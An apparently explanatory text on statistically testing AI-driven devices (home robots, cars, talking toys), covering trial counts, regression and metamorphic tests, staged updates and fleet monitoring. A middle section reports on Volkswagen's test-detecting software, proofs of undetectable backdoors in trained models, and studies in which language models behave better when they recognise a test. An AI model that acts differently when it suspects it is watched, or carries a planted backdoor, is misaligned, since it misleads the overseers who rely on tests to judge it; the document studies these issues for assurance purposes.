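Scenario tests create difficult situations on purpose. If the engineers already suspect that low sun causes errors, they can test only in low sun. The model gets 2% of those encounters wrong, so 149 of them have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. Encounters drawn at random would have to number 15,000 to give the same chance. But if the real problem is a wet floor that reflects the frame, the 149 low-sun trials won't reveal it.

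To turn the result into a failure rate, the engineers need to know how often each kind of situation occurs. If situation *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all encounters and the model fails in a fraction *pᵢ* of them, the overall rate is

$$p = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

If low sun makes up 1% of encounters and the device fails in 2% of those, low-sun failures again occur in 1 in 5,000 encounters. If the true share is 3%, the rate is three times as high, and more testing in low sun will not correct the 1% estimate.

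Finding more faults doesn't always make a product much safer. Littlewood and Strigini mention large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao and colleagues (2025) put the share in IBM software at over 60%, though the two papers are probably describing the same data. A scenario test that finds ten faults of this kind may improve safety less than a random test that finds one fault customers would meet every month. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. A manufacturer would do well to use scenarios to find faults and keep a separate set of random tests to estimate how often the finished model fails.

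### Pooled fleet mileage

Once devices are in use, the manufacturer can pool data on how they perform. Waymo's cars, for example, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the areas where it operates, and reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 82% fewer with any injury. It had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than expected, which implies about 3 crashes where about 58 were expected.

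These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The data come from the company, but it must report such crashes to the American road safety agency, and outsiders can download the figures and repeat the calculations. The comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities get almost no snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results are good evidence about driving on these streets, but much weaker evidence about other conditions, such as a mountain road in January.

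Waymo's total mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that doesn't settle the question of deaths. Their figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car never changes, and it is based on a death rate for all American roads. Waymo itself considers its mileage too small for a separate statistical comparison of deaths.

The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that it evaluates each new version separately before release. Splitting them may soon be practical for serious injuries. Human drivers in the comparison have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week and could cover that distance in a few months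 at most.

A fleet can collect this evidence only after the new version is on the road. Home robots would collect it even faster, since 10,000 of them would meet 15,000 glass doors in a day and a half, but by then about three customers would have seen their robot drive into one.

### Choosing which situations to test

Engineers usually start with a written description of each situation and make it more precise in steps. For example, "The robot approaches a closed glass door" becomes a set of ranges, such as a speed of 0.2 to 0.8 metres a second and a sun 0 to 60 degrees above the horizon. Each test then uses one value from every range. Coverage is the share of planned combinations of values that the tests include. For cars, UN Regulation No 185 legally requires some coverage.

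The number of combinations to test grows very quickly with the number of features. Ten features, such as the type of frame, the dirt on the glass and the angle of approach, with four settings each, give 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about two years to test at one a minute. Engineers can instead choose a few dozen tests that include every pair of settings from different features at least once. These tests would include clean glass with a low sun, but might miss a fault that appears only when the angle is also steep.

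Full coverage can still miss a fault. If the model fails in 2% of encounters with clean glass and a low sun, a single test will pass 98% of the time, and the engineers will mark that combination as covered. The divisions between settings are also somewhat arbitrary. If "low sun" means anything below 15 degrees and the model fails only between 4 and 6, a test at 10 degrees counts as coverage but misses the fault.

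Engineers use boundary tests to look for the point where the robot's behaviour changes. If the robot stops correctly with the sun at 60 degrees but drives on at 5, they can test the midpoint and keep halving the range that contains the change. This locates a boundary to within a degree in six more runs, and they can then concentrate their trials around it.

An engineer who has tested a steel beam with a heavy load can be confident about lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this reasoning doesn't work for software, which often fails because of an unusual combination of conditions rather than an extreme value of one. A trained model may handle the brightest and darkest rooms correctly but fail at some light levels in between. Boundary tests should therefore supplement random trials.

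### Comparing a version with the previous one

A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same inputs to find anything the new one has made worse. Here is a hypothetical result for 20,000 recorded scenes:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 19,982 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 2 |

The number of mistakes has fallen from 12 to 8, but six of the eight are new. Only the 16 scenes on which the versions differ help show which is better, and the new version was right on 10 of them and the old version on 6. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do at least this well by chance about 23% of the time. The six new mistakes are still worth studying, especially if they all involve glass doors.

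Recorded scenes are of limited use for testing devices that move. If the new version turns left where the old one went straight, the recording still shows the view from the old path, so the engineers need a simulator or a real room to see what happens next.

A regression set also becomes less useful for measuring the failure rate, because engineers add past failures to it and train later models to handle them. After a few versions, a perfect score may only mean that the model has learned those scenes. The manufacturer can instead measure the failure rate on a random set that nobody uses for training, and replace that set regularly.

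How much of the old version's evidence carries over to a new one depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. In an example from Zhao and colleagues (2020), the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for the claim described earlier. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than the old version needed. The total rises so steeply because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the old version, and it supports the new one only if the new one is no worse. A good regression test could greatly reduce the driving needed if it raised confidence from 80% to 99%. It is unlikely to remove the need for driving, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version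 needs some testing on the road.

### Metamorphic tests

In a metamorphic test, engineers change an input in a way that should either leave the output unchanged or change it in a known way. If they slightly brighten a picture of a glass door, a robot should still stop. If they rotate a photo of a skin mole, a diagnostic device should give the same diagnosis. If they mirror a road scene without signs, a lane-keeping system should steer the same amount in the opposite direction.

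Testers can compare a device's answers on original and altered pictures without knowing the right answers. With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and 20 changes to each, a computer can run 20,000 comparisons overnight. If two answers differ when they shouldn't, at least one is wrong, and a person only has to look at those cases.

A model can pass this test by being consistently wrong, for example if the robot wrongly identifies an open passage in the original picture and in all 20 altered ones. The 20 variations are also closely related, so the engineers can't count 20,000 independent encounters in the trial-number formula.

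The engineers have to be sure that the change shouldn't matter. Brightening a picture a lot may hide the only visible edge of the glass, and mirroring a road sign can change its meaning. It is often safer to test only the direction in which the behaviour changes. For example, adding fog to a scene shouldn't make a car drive faster, even if nobody can say exactly how much it should slow down.

### Scoring speech and motion

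A test of whether a robot stops at a glass door is easy to score because it has only two outcomes. A talking toy's answer to a child who asks why people die is harder to score, because there are many good and bad answers and reasonable adults will disagree about some of them. Comparing the toy's answer with a single stored answer would reject nearly every good one.

Manufacturers can search a device's answers for forbidden words, ask people to judge the answers against written criteria, or use another language model as the judge. A word search is fast and repeatable, but it would miss dangerous advice that contains no forbidden words, such as a friendly suggestion to climb onto the roof. People understand more, but they are slow and inconsistent. Suppose two people each flag 30 of 1,000 answers, and only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 96% of all the answers, but on only 10 of the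 50 that at least one of them flagged. For rare failures, the manufacturer should look at agreement on the flagged answers, and probably rewrite the criteria if it is this low.

A judging model can reduce the number of answers people have to read. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are unacceptable, and the model flags 9 of them along with 1% of the good ones. People then have to read about 109 answers instead of 10,000. Reading only the flagged answers won't reveal the bad one the model missed, so they also need to read a random sample of the rest. If the judging model was trained on similar data to the toy's model, the two may share blind spots, much like the camera and the ultrasonic sensor.

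Motion is easier to score if engineers judge the result rather than the path, because a robot carrying a cup across a room can take many acceptable routes. The test might require it to arrive within a minute, spill nothing and stay at least 30 centimetres from any person. Recording the actual distance is better than recording only a pass. A robot that stops 40, 35 and 3 centimetres from three glass doors passes a no-collision test each time, but the 3-centimetre result needs an explanation.

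Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue against predicting accident rates from one kind of near miss, the disengagement, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. A falling number of disengagements helps with planning, but it doesn't establish a safe accident rate, because the drivers may have become less willing to intervene.

### Repeating a test when the output varies

A talking toy may answer the same question safely 19 times and badly the twentieth, so one good answer is weak evidence that the toy will always answer that question safely. To have a 95% chance of seeing a bad answer that occurs 5% of the time, a tester has to ask the question 59 times.

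It is usually better to start with many different questions and then repeat the ones that produced a bad or doubtful answer than to ask every question 59 times. Suppose one question in 100 is risky, and the toy answers each risky question badly 5% of the time. If the tester asks 6,000 different questions once each, the chance of hearing at least one bad answer is 95%. If the tester asks 60 questions 100 times each, the chance is 45%, because the 60 may not include a risky one.

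Test results also depend on how the runs are combined. A robot that succeeds in 98% of attempts at loading a dishwasher will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it has only an 82% chance of succeeding all ten times. A customer who uses it once a day will see about seven failures a year. A manufacturer that reports only the best of ten attempts therefore makes its robot look much more reliable than it is.

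Engineers can often make a model's output repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value for its random numbers. This helps them compare two units or check whether a fault is still there. A single seed shows only one of the answers the model could give to a given input, so release tests should use many seeds.

### What to repeat on the production line

A short line test can reuse some of these cases. The engineers might choose 20 stored scenes on which the new and previous versions give different answers. These would detect a robot with the old weights even if someone had misconfigured the hash check. The engineers could add the low-margin images that reveal a bad conversion, one live approach to a glass door, and one movement with a realistic load. A toy could answer a few fixed questions with a fixed seed. The stored scenes take seconds and the whole set perhaps three minutes. Each case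 should be one that the approved version passes reliably, so that a failure suggests a fault in the unit.

The line could also test each robot once in a varied scene, using a machine that changes the door, the lamps and the angle every time. Before rejecting a robot that fails, the technician should run a second robot through the same scene. If the second robot also fails to stop, the fault is probably shared, and repairing the first robot would achieve nothing. If the second robot stops and the first keeps failing, the first probably has a unit fault.

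Testing each robot in the batch of 10,000 for one minute would give the engineers 10,000 extra encounters with the shared model, and they could combine the results as long as the version stayed the same. Those encounters would cover only the conditions the test bay can produce, so a windowless bay would need a very strong lamp mounted low behind the glass.

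## Behaviour that appears only outside the test

A robot's record in 15,000 test encounters is evidence of how it will behave in customers' homes only if it behaves the same way in both places. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example of a mass-produced product that behaved differently outside the test. Their software detected the official emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

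### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The evidence came from a West Virginia University project funded with about $69,000 from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. European researchers had already found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times their NOx limits on certain roads, and the project made similar measurements in the United States.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three cars without naming them. CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions centre, later identified them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The team put portable instruments in each car and drove five routes in California: a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. None of the cars showed a fault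 code. The two Volkswagens also took the official test on rollers in the state regulator's laboratory.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory, compared with the limit | NOx on the road, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just under 40% | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Not measured | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain road |

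The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. Only the laboratory test included a cold start, which normally raises NOx emissions, so a cold engine couldn't explain the difference. The team also drove the Passat almost 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

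These measurements showed that something was wrong but did not reveal the cause. In September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

### Why sampling more cars could not help

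The fault was in software that all the cars shared, so every car off the line would have passed the official test. Each would also have passed a hash check, because it carried exactly the software Volkswagen intended.

Checks on cars already in use had the same weakness. Thompson and colleagues explain that American testers repeated the laboratory tests on cars with at least 50,000 miles on them, and that no rule required a road test. The Swedish Transport Agency (2014) tested 65 vehicles of 13 types on the European approval cycle, and also tried out the laboratory cycle that was planned to replace it. A programme like this can find a worn catalyst, but software that detects the test can change how the car behaves each time it is tested.

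The trial-number formula fails for the same reason. Suppose a device detects a share *r* of its test encounters and makes no mistakes in those. If its failure rate in use is *p*, the rate in the test is

$$p_{\text{test}} = (1-r)\,p$$

If *r* is 90%, only about 1,500 of 15,000 clean encounters are evidence about use, and they support a claim of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 5,000. If *r* is 100%, no number of clean encounters supports any claim about use.

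### What regulators changed

Soon after accusing Volkswagen, EPA wrote to tell car manufacturers that it would add checks for such software to its own testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It did not tell them what the checks would be, so they could not design a car specifically to pass them.

A European working group had started on the problem before the scandal. It considered two changes to the approval test, randomly generated laboratory cycles and measurements on the road. Most of its members' road data was not public, but ICCT (2014) used some of it in a study of 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. Since September 2017, the European Union has required a road test to approve new car types. Traffic, weather and gradients vary between drives, which makes the test less repeatable but much harder to anticipate.

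### Conditions missing from the test

A device can also behave differently in use without detecting that it is being tested. The BMW may be an example, since the regulators' notice in September 2015 concerned only Volkswagen and Audi cars. Systems that clean exhaust with urea, as the BMW's does, work less well at low speed and low load. A test with little slow traffic would make such a system look better than it is, even if nobody intended that.

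The home robot that fails in low sun has the same kind of problem, which wider scenario coverage can reveal.

### Rare inputs and planted behaviour

Some bad behaviour appears only on inputs so rare that random testing is very unlikely to include one. This can be accidental. For example, image classifiers commonly misclassify pictures that differ very slightly from ones they classify correctly. If whoever trained the model added the behaviour deliberately, researchers call it a backdoor, and that person knows which inputs trigger it.

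In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a buyer can always find a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank checks the model on ordinary applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

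"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results, which differ in how much of the model the buyer can examine. The first covers a buyer who can only send inputs and read outputs. In that case, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any model, and no buyer with realistic computing power could find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, which also protect a robot's manifest.

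The other result shows that a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers used in training can hide a backdoor even from a buyer who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, are too hard to solve in practice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a class of deeper networks, with restrictions on their design.

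A robot manufacturer that buys its vision model from a supplier therefore can't rely on hashes, signatures or random trials to rule out a backdoor. If one ordinary input in a trillion set off the backdoor, a computer testing 1,000 inputs a second would need about 95 years for a 95% chance of finding one. These proofs show that such a backdoor is possible, but they provide no evidence that anyone has put one in a product.

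Later papers have narrowed the problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studied triggers chosen at random. It found that when computing power is limited, defending against a backdoor is easier than learning the task from scratch, but impossible for models complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add 3 and 4, the user picks a random number, say 10, and has the program calculate 3 + 10 and 4 − 10, then add the results. Whoever planted the errors can't predict which sums the program will receive. Each attempt is right more than half the time, so a majority vote over many attempts is almost always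 right. The method only works for tasks with a simple mathematical structure, such as those where the correct answers lie close to a straight line or a polynomial, and recognising a glass door probably isn't one of them.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can act only through the labels of the training examples. The model learns such a backdoor from examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it too. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. This doesn't contradict the 2022 result, which relies on other ways of planting a backdoor. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which a manufacturer might get only after something has gone wrong.

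### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected the emissions test. Large language models, which generate text and increasingly carry out tasks on computers, have learned to tell many tests from real use without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often its written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported a rise from 20% to 80% during training. Counting mentions gives only a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rate of awareness significant and "not always verbalized".

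Li and colleagues showed 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The study measured what models can do when asked, and it doesn't establish that they consider the question unprompted or act differently when they think they are being tested.

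Some evidence suggests that AI models act differently when they believe they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. After the training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model did this in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models break rules less often when they believe they are being tested, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

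In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one task.

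Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of sessions showed internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives almost no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

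These studies tested only large language models, not robots, cars, medical devices or toys, so they provide no direct evidence that the trained model in a manufactured device recognises its factory test. The concern applies most readily to a talking toy that uses one of these language models. A small vision model that only looks for obstacles is much less likely to represent anything like the idea of a test. It could still do better in the test bay if, for example, engineers trained it on recordings from that bay and it learned what that particular door looks like.

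### Varied and unannounced tests

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating because testers could measure the exhaust during ordinary driving. A tester could do much the same with a home robot by buying it in a shop, putting it in a furnished flat and recording what it does. For a talking toy, the tester should use an ordinary customer account, so that the account doesn't identify the conversation as a test to the company's server.

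When the gap between test and use is large, relatively few trials are enough to find it. Suppose the robot made a mistake in 1 in 5,000 encounters in the manufacturer's test, but makes one in 500 in homes. An unannounced test of 1,500 encounters would produce three mistakes on average. If the manufacturer's figure were right, three or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Even a natural test would miss behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger found in no ordinary home.

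Realistic tests are difficult to build for language models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If a strange request would make a model equally suspicious in real use, the test is still representative. Suspicion caused by something that exists only in the test, such as a fake file system, is a bigger problem. OpenAI has warned that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next.

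### Comparing test logs with field logs

A manufacturer can check whether a device behaves differently in use by comparing test records with records from similar situations outside the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI did this with six models, measuring how often they respected warnings in a safety test and in anonymised records from Codex, its programming tool.

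The models did worse in test runs than in real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The purpose they inferred for the test seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions. A test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is. However, the test and real situations could be matched only approximately.

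Matching conditions is just as important for robots, so engineers have to compare encounters in low sun during the test with encounters in low sun in homes. The logs may also omit the most important failures, because a robot that mistakes a glass door for an open passage will record an open passage. Engineers have to learn of the error from the robot's collision sensor or a customer's complaint.

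### Examining the model's internals

An engineer can, in principle, find a second set of engine settings by reading a car's source code. A trained model has no equivalent passage to read, so researchers look for patterns in the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple formula applied to these numbers could distinguish test prompts from real ones well above chance in all six models studied.

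Researchers can then weaken the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions, and other results changed little. Anthropic concluded that its tests might understate misuse in real conditions. Alternatively, it suggested, suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case weakening the pattern would remove a useful defence.

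*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that the term "evaluation awareness" covers several different abilities, so a method that finds one may miss another. The 2022 proof sets a firmer limit on detecting backdoors, because no practical examination of the weights would reveal them in the models it covers.

A robot manufacturer with access to its own model could try the same experiment. It should expect the first step to succeed, since the internal numbers for the test bay and for customers' homes will differ just because the rooms look different. Engineers would learn more by removing that difference and measuring whether the robot still stops at the same doors.

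## Updates and checks after sale

A factory pass describes a device on the day it ships. A year later, a home robot may have new model weights, a worn wheel motor and a scratched lens, and some of the factory's results will no longer apply to it.

### Over-the-air updates

An over-the-air update sends new software or weights to devices already in use. It invalidates the release tests of learned behaviour, because those tests covered the old weights. The new files also won't match the approved hashes. The factory's measurements of the camera bracket and the wiring are unaffected.

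In 2023, most car updates concerned navigation and entertainment, and only Tesla sent complex ones that changed how driver assistance behaved, according to *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023), by IAMTS, an alliance of vehicle-testing organisations, and CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection bodies. The two organisations expected safety-critical updates to become much more common, for instance to let a system drive in more conditions. The robot maker Figure can now send new behaviours to its whole fleet at once.

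An update can also reach hardware that the engineers no longer have available to test. The first robots sold may have a different camera module from later ones, and their motors have aged. Some robots stay offline for months, so one might update directly from version 3 to version 6, which nobody will have tested unless the engineers planned for it.

### Models on remote servers

When a company replaces the model on its server that a talking toy relies on, every earlier result about what the toy says is out of date, even though the toy's own hash stays the same and its microphone and loudspeaker still match their factory records.

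If the toy company rents the model from a supplier, the supplier might compress it to save money or retire it, which would leave no old version to return to. In its contract, the company can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of any change, then use model equality testing to check that the supplier complies.

A remote model does have the advantage that, if the new version turns out to be bad, the company can switch every toy back within minutes, including those that were turned off when the problem appeared.

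### Learning in use

Suppose a robot learns routes from its household, and the owners leave a glass door open all summer. The robot may learn that the doorway is always clear and rely less on its camera there. When the owners close the door in October, the robot drives into the glass. A robot next door that left the factory with identical weights has learned something different.

When robots learn in use, a test of one no longer covers them all. A bad habit is then a unit fault that appears after sale, so the number of robots tested matters again. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of robots have picked up a dangerous habit, engineers would have to examine 299 randomly chosen robots and find the habit in none of them. They would also have to test each one in many situations, probably by copying its weights into a simulator.

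The hash check stops working too, because legitimate learning changes the file just as tampering does. A designer can avoid much of this by keeping the obstacle model fixed and storing the household's map and routes in a separate file. The station can still check the fixed part, and the owner can delete the separate file if the robot starts behaving oddly.

The robot maker Figure uses data from its robots to train the model they all share. Engineers can test the retrained model once before sending it out, like any other new version.

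### Wear and repairs

Wear does not change a device's files, but it invalidates the calibration and the functional tests. Repairs can do the same. For example, if a garage replaces a car's windscreen without recalibrating the camera behind it, the calibration done at the car plant is no longer valid.

IAMTS and CITA describe what such faults did to lane keeping, which steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane.

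| Fault | Effect on the car | Warning to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Camera calibrated wrongly, but within the manufacturer's tolerance | Pulled strongly to one side and sometimes switched lane keeping off for about 10 minutes, then worked normally | None reported |
| Stone chip of 6 to 9 millimetres in front of the camera | Sometimes switched lane keeping off and left the lane in a bend | None |
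| Dirt in front of the camera | Sometimes switched lane keeping off and left the lane in a bend | No sound, and a warning light only when the dirt got worse |
| Loose power connection | Switched lane keeping off in mid-turn, so the wheel sprang back and the car moved well into the next lane | Warning light |

The stone chip is the most worrying of these, because a driver might not connect a small mark on the glass with the steering. The loose connection did trigger the light, but the car was already changing lanes.

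### How a manufacturer releases an update

Engineers first run regression tests on an update. They should run these tests on every hardware version in customers' homes, and also test installing the update from each older software version still in use.

The manufacturer then signs the manifest, and each robot checks the signature before it installs anything. A well-designed robot downloads the new files into a second storage area while it keeps running the old ones. It switches to the new version while charging, and switches back automatically if that version fails to start.

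Engineers first release the update to a small group of robots, while the rest of the fleet keeps the old version. They watch the group for a set period and compare it with the rest. If nothing goes wrong, they release the update to a larger share, then to the whole fleet. It helps to write down beforehand which results will stop the release, since people under pressure to ship tend to find reasons why a failure doesn't count.

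If something goes wrong, the manufacturer stops the release and returns the updated robots to the old version. But secure devices often refuse older software, to stop intruders from reinstalling a version with a known weakness, so the manufacturer needs a signed exception. The old version may also be unable to read a map that the new one saved in a different format. And if the update fixed a dangerous fault, returning to the old version brings that fault back.

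### What a small group can show

The small group is a sample, and its size in robot-hours determines what it can reveal. Suppose an update causes one failure per 100,000 robot-hours. If 100 robots run it for a week at 10 hours a day, they complete 7,000 robot-hours, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$1 - e^{-7{,}000/100{,}000} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7%. The full fleet of 10,000 robots runs 100,000 hours a day, so it would have about one failure every day.

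A week without failures among 100 robots therefore provides little information about rare faults. With 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above about one per 2,300 hours, and at that rate the full fleet would have 43 failures a day.

| Robots with the update for a week | Robot-hours | Chance of seeing the fault | Failure rate that a clean week rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,000 | 7% | 1 in 2,300 hours |
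| 1,000 | 70,000 | 50% | 1 in 23,000 hours |
| 3,000 | 210,000 | 88% | 1 in 70,000 hours |
| 10,000 | 700,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 234,000 hours |

If the manufacturer spends a week at each of the first three sizes, it has a 94% chance of seeing the fault before the last 7,000 robots get the update.

Staging prevents few failures when a fault is this rare. Somebody will experience the first failure whether the update is on 100 robots or 10,000, so staging can only prevent later ones. If engineers take three days to recognise the problem and stop the release, the full fleet will have about three more failures in that time, while a group of 100 would almost certainly have none. Staging helps far more with common faults. An update that fails once in 100 hours would cause about 3,000 failures across the fleet in three days, but only 30 in the small group.

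A slower release also leaves faults in place for longer. If the update fixes the glass door fault, which makes the fleet misjudge about two doors a day, releasing it in stages over three weeks would result in about 36 more misjudged doors than releasing it immediately.

The robot-hours from a trial are full evidence about the fleet only if the trial group resembles it. Manufacturers often start with employees or volunteers, who may live in similar homes and be more tolerant of faults. Even a random group can miss a fault that depends on the home. If an update fails in only one home in 500, perhaps because of an unusual floor, a trial in 100 homes has an 18% chance of including such a home, and running it for a year wouldn't raise that chance. A trial in June will also miss faults caused by low winter sun, whichever homes it includes.

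### Jeep's withdrawn update

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an update for the entertainment system of its Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. Owners soon began posting about error messages and sudden losses of power while driving, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The next day, a company representative urged people on an owners' forum not to install the update. WardsAuto reports that Jeep withdrew it soon after release, but that many owners had already downloaded it.

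The manufacturer, FCA US, explained in its letter to owners that the update could interrupt communication between the car's wireless unit and the processor that controls the hybrid drive. The processor might then reset while the car was moving. This was ordinary software, not a trained model, but the cars shared the fault. The company estimated that all 24,238 cars it recalled had the defect, according to Dealership Guy's *Stellantis is recalling over 24K Jeep Wrangler plug in hybrids* (2025). Regression tests that covered only the entertainment system would have missed it.

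Releasing the update to a small group first would probably have revealed this fault. The EV Report says the company began investigating on 14 October, after more than 200 reports, and mentions no accidents or injuries. If those reports came from 200 different cars, about one in 120 of the recalled cars had been reported within four days. An initial release to 1% of the recalled cars, or 242 cars, would have had about an 87% chance of leading to at least one report. The real chance may have been higher, since some owners never installed the update.

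Returning to the old version solved the problem. According to The Drive's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA Bricked Wrangler 4xes*, it was also safe because the update hadn't fixed anything critical.

### Monitoring devices in use

Once an update has reached every device, the manufacturer depends on what the devices record. A useful log for a home robot includes the software and hardware versions, running hours, collisions, emergency stops, error codes, motor currents and temperatures. It might also keep a few seconds of video from before each collision. Figure tracks the health, location and operating status of its robots in real time, and says that running more robots for longer has exposed failures that were "invisible at a smaller scale".

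The arithmetic supports Figure's claim. If a failure occurs on average once in 100,000 hours of operation, ten robots running 10 hours a day have a 0.7% chance of showing it in a week. With 350 robots, about the number Figure had delivered when it made the claim, the chance is 22%.

Figure's robots can also recover from some faults by falling back to a simpler way of working. This helps the customer but can hide a growing problem, so the log should record every fallback, even when the robot finishes its task.

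To detect a change in the failure rate, engineers need to know how much the number of failures varies by chance. The example fleet misjudges about 14 glass doors a week. Suppose each mistake ends in a bump that the robot logs, and engineers set an alarm to go off at 25 bumps in a week. If nothing has changed, the alarm will go off about once in 200 weeks. If an update doubles the failure rate, the alarm has about a 74% chance of going off in the first week.

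The rate can also rise because the robots meet different situations. Engineers can look for this by comparing the inputs in homes with those in the release tests:

| Light at the glass door | Share of release tests | Share of encounters in homes |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 60% | 50% |
| Dim | 39% | 47% |
| Low sun | 1% | 3% |

A simple measure of the change is half the sum of the differences,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

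where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the two shares for each kind of light. Here it is 10 percentage points. It would also be 10 points if homes were merely dimmer than the tests and low sun were no more common. But this model makes its mistakes in low sun, so the small change in the last row triples its failure rate. Engineers should therefore weight each difference by how badly the model does in that situation. They will still miss a change in something they never thought to log, such as wet floors.

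Privacy limits what a manufacturer can collect. Video from inside a home is the most useful evidence about a vision model but also the most intrusive, and a talking toy's log contains a child's conversations. A device can be set to send only totals, such as bumps per hour, but totals can't show what was in front of the camera. The manufacturer can instead ask owners to share recordings. If 30% agree, the one-in-100,000-hour failure appears in the shared data about every three days instead of daily, and their homes may not be typical.

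Many failures are never reported to the manufacturer. If customers have to report bumps themselves and only one in ten does, engineers need ten weeks to collect the evidence that complete logs would provide in one. Reporting also varies with the kind of failure. A driver whose Jeep loses power on a motorway posts about it on a forum the same day, but nobody may ever report a toy's bad advice to a child playing alone. A news story can also double the number of complaints while the failure rate stays the same.

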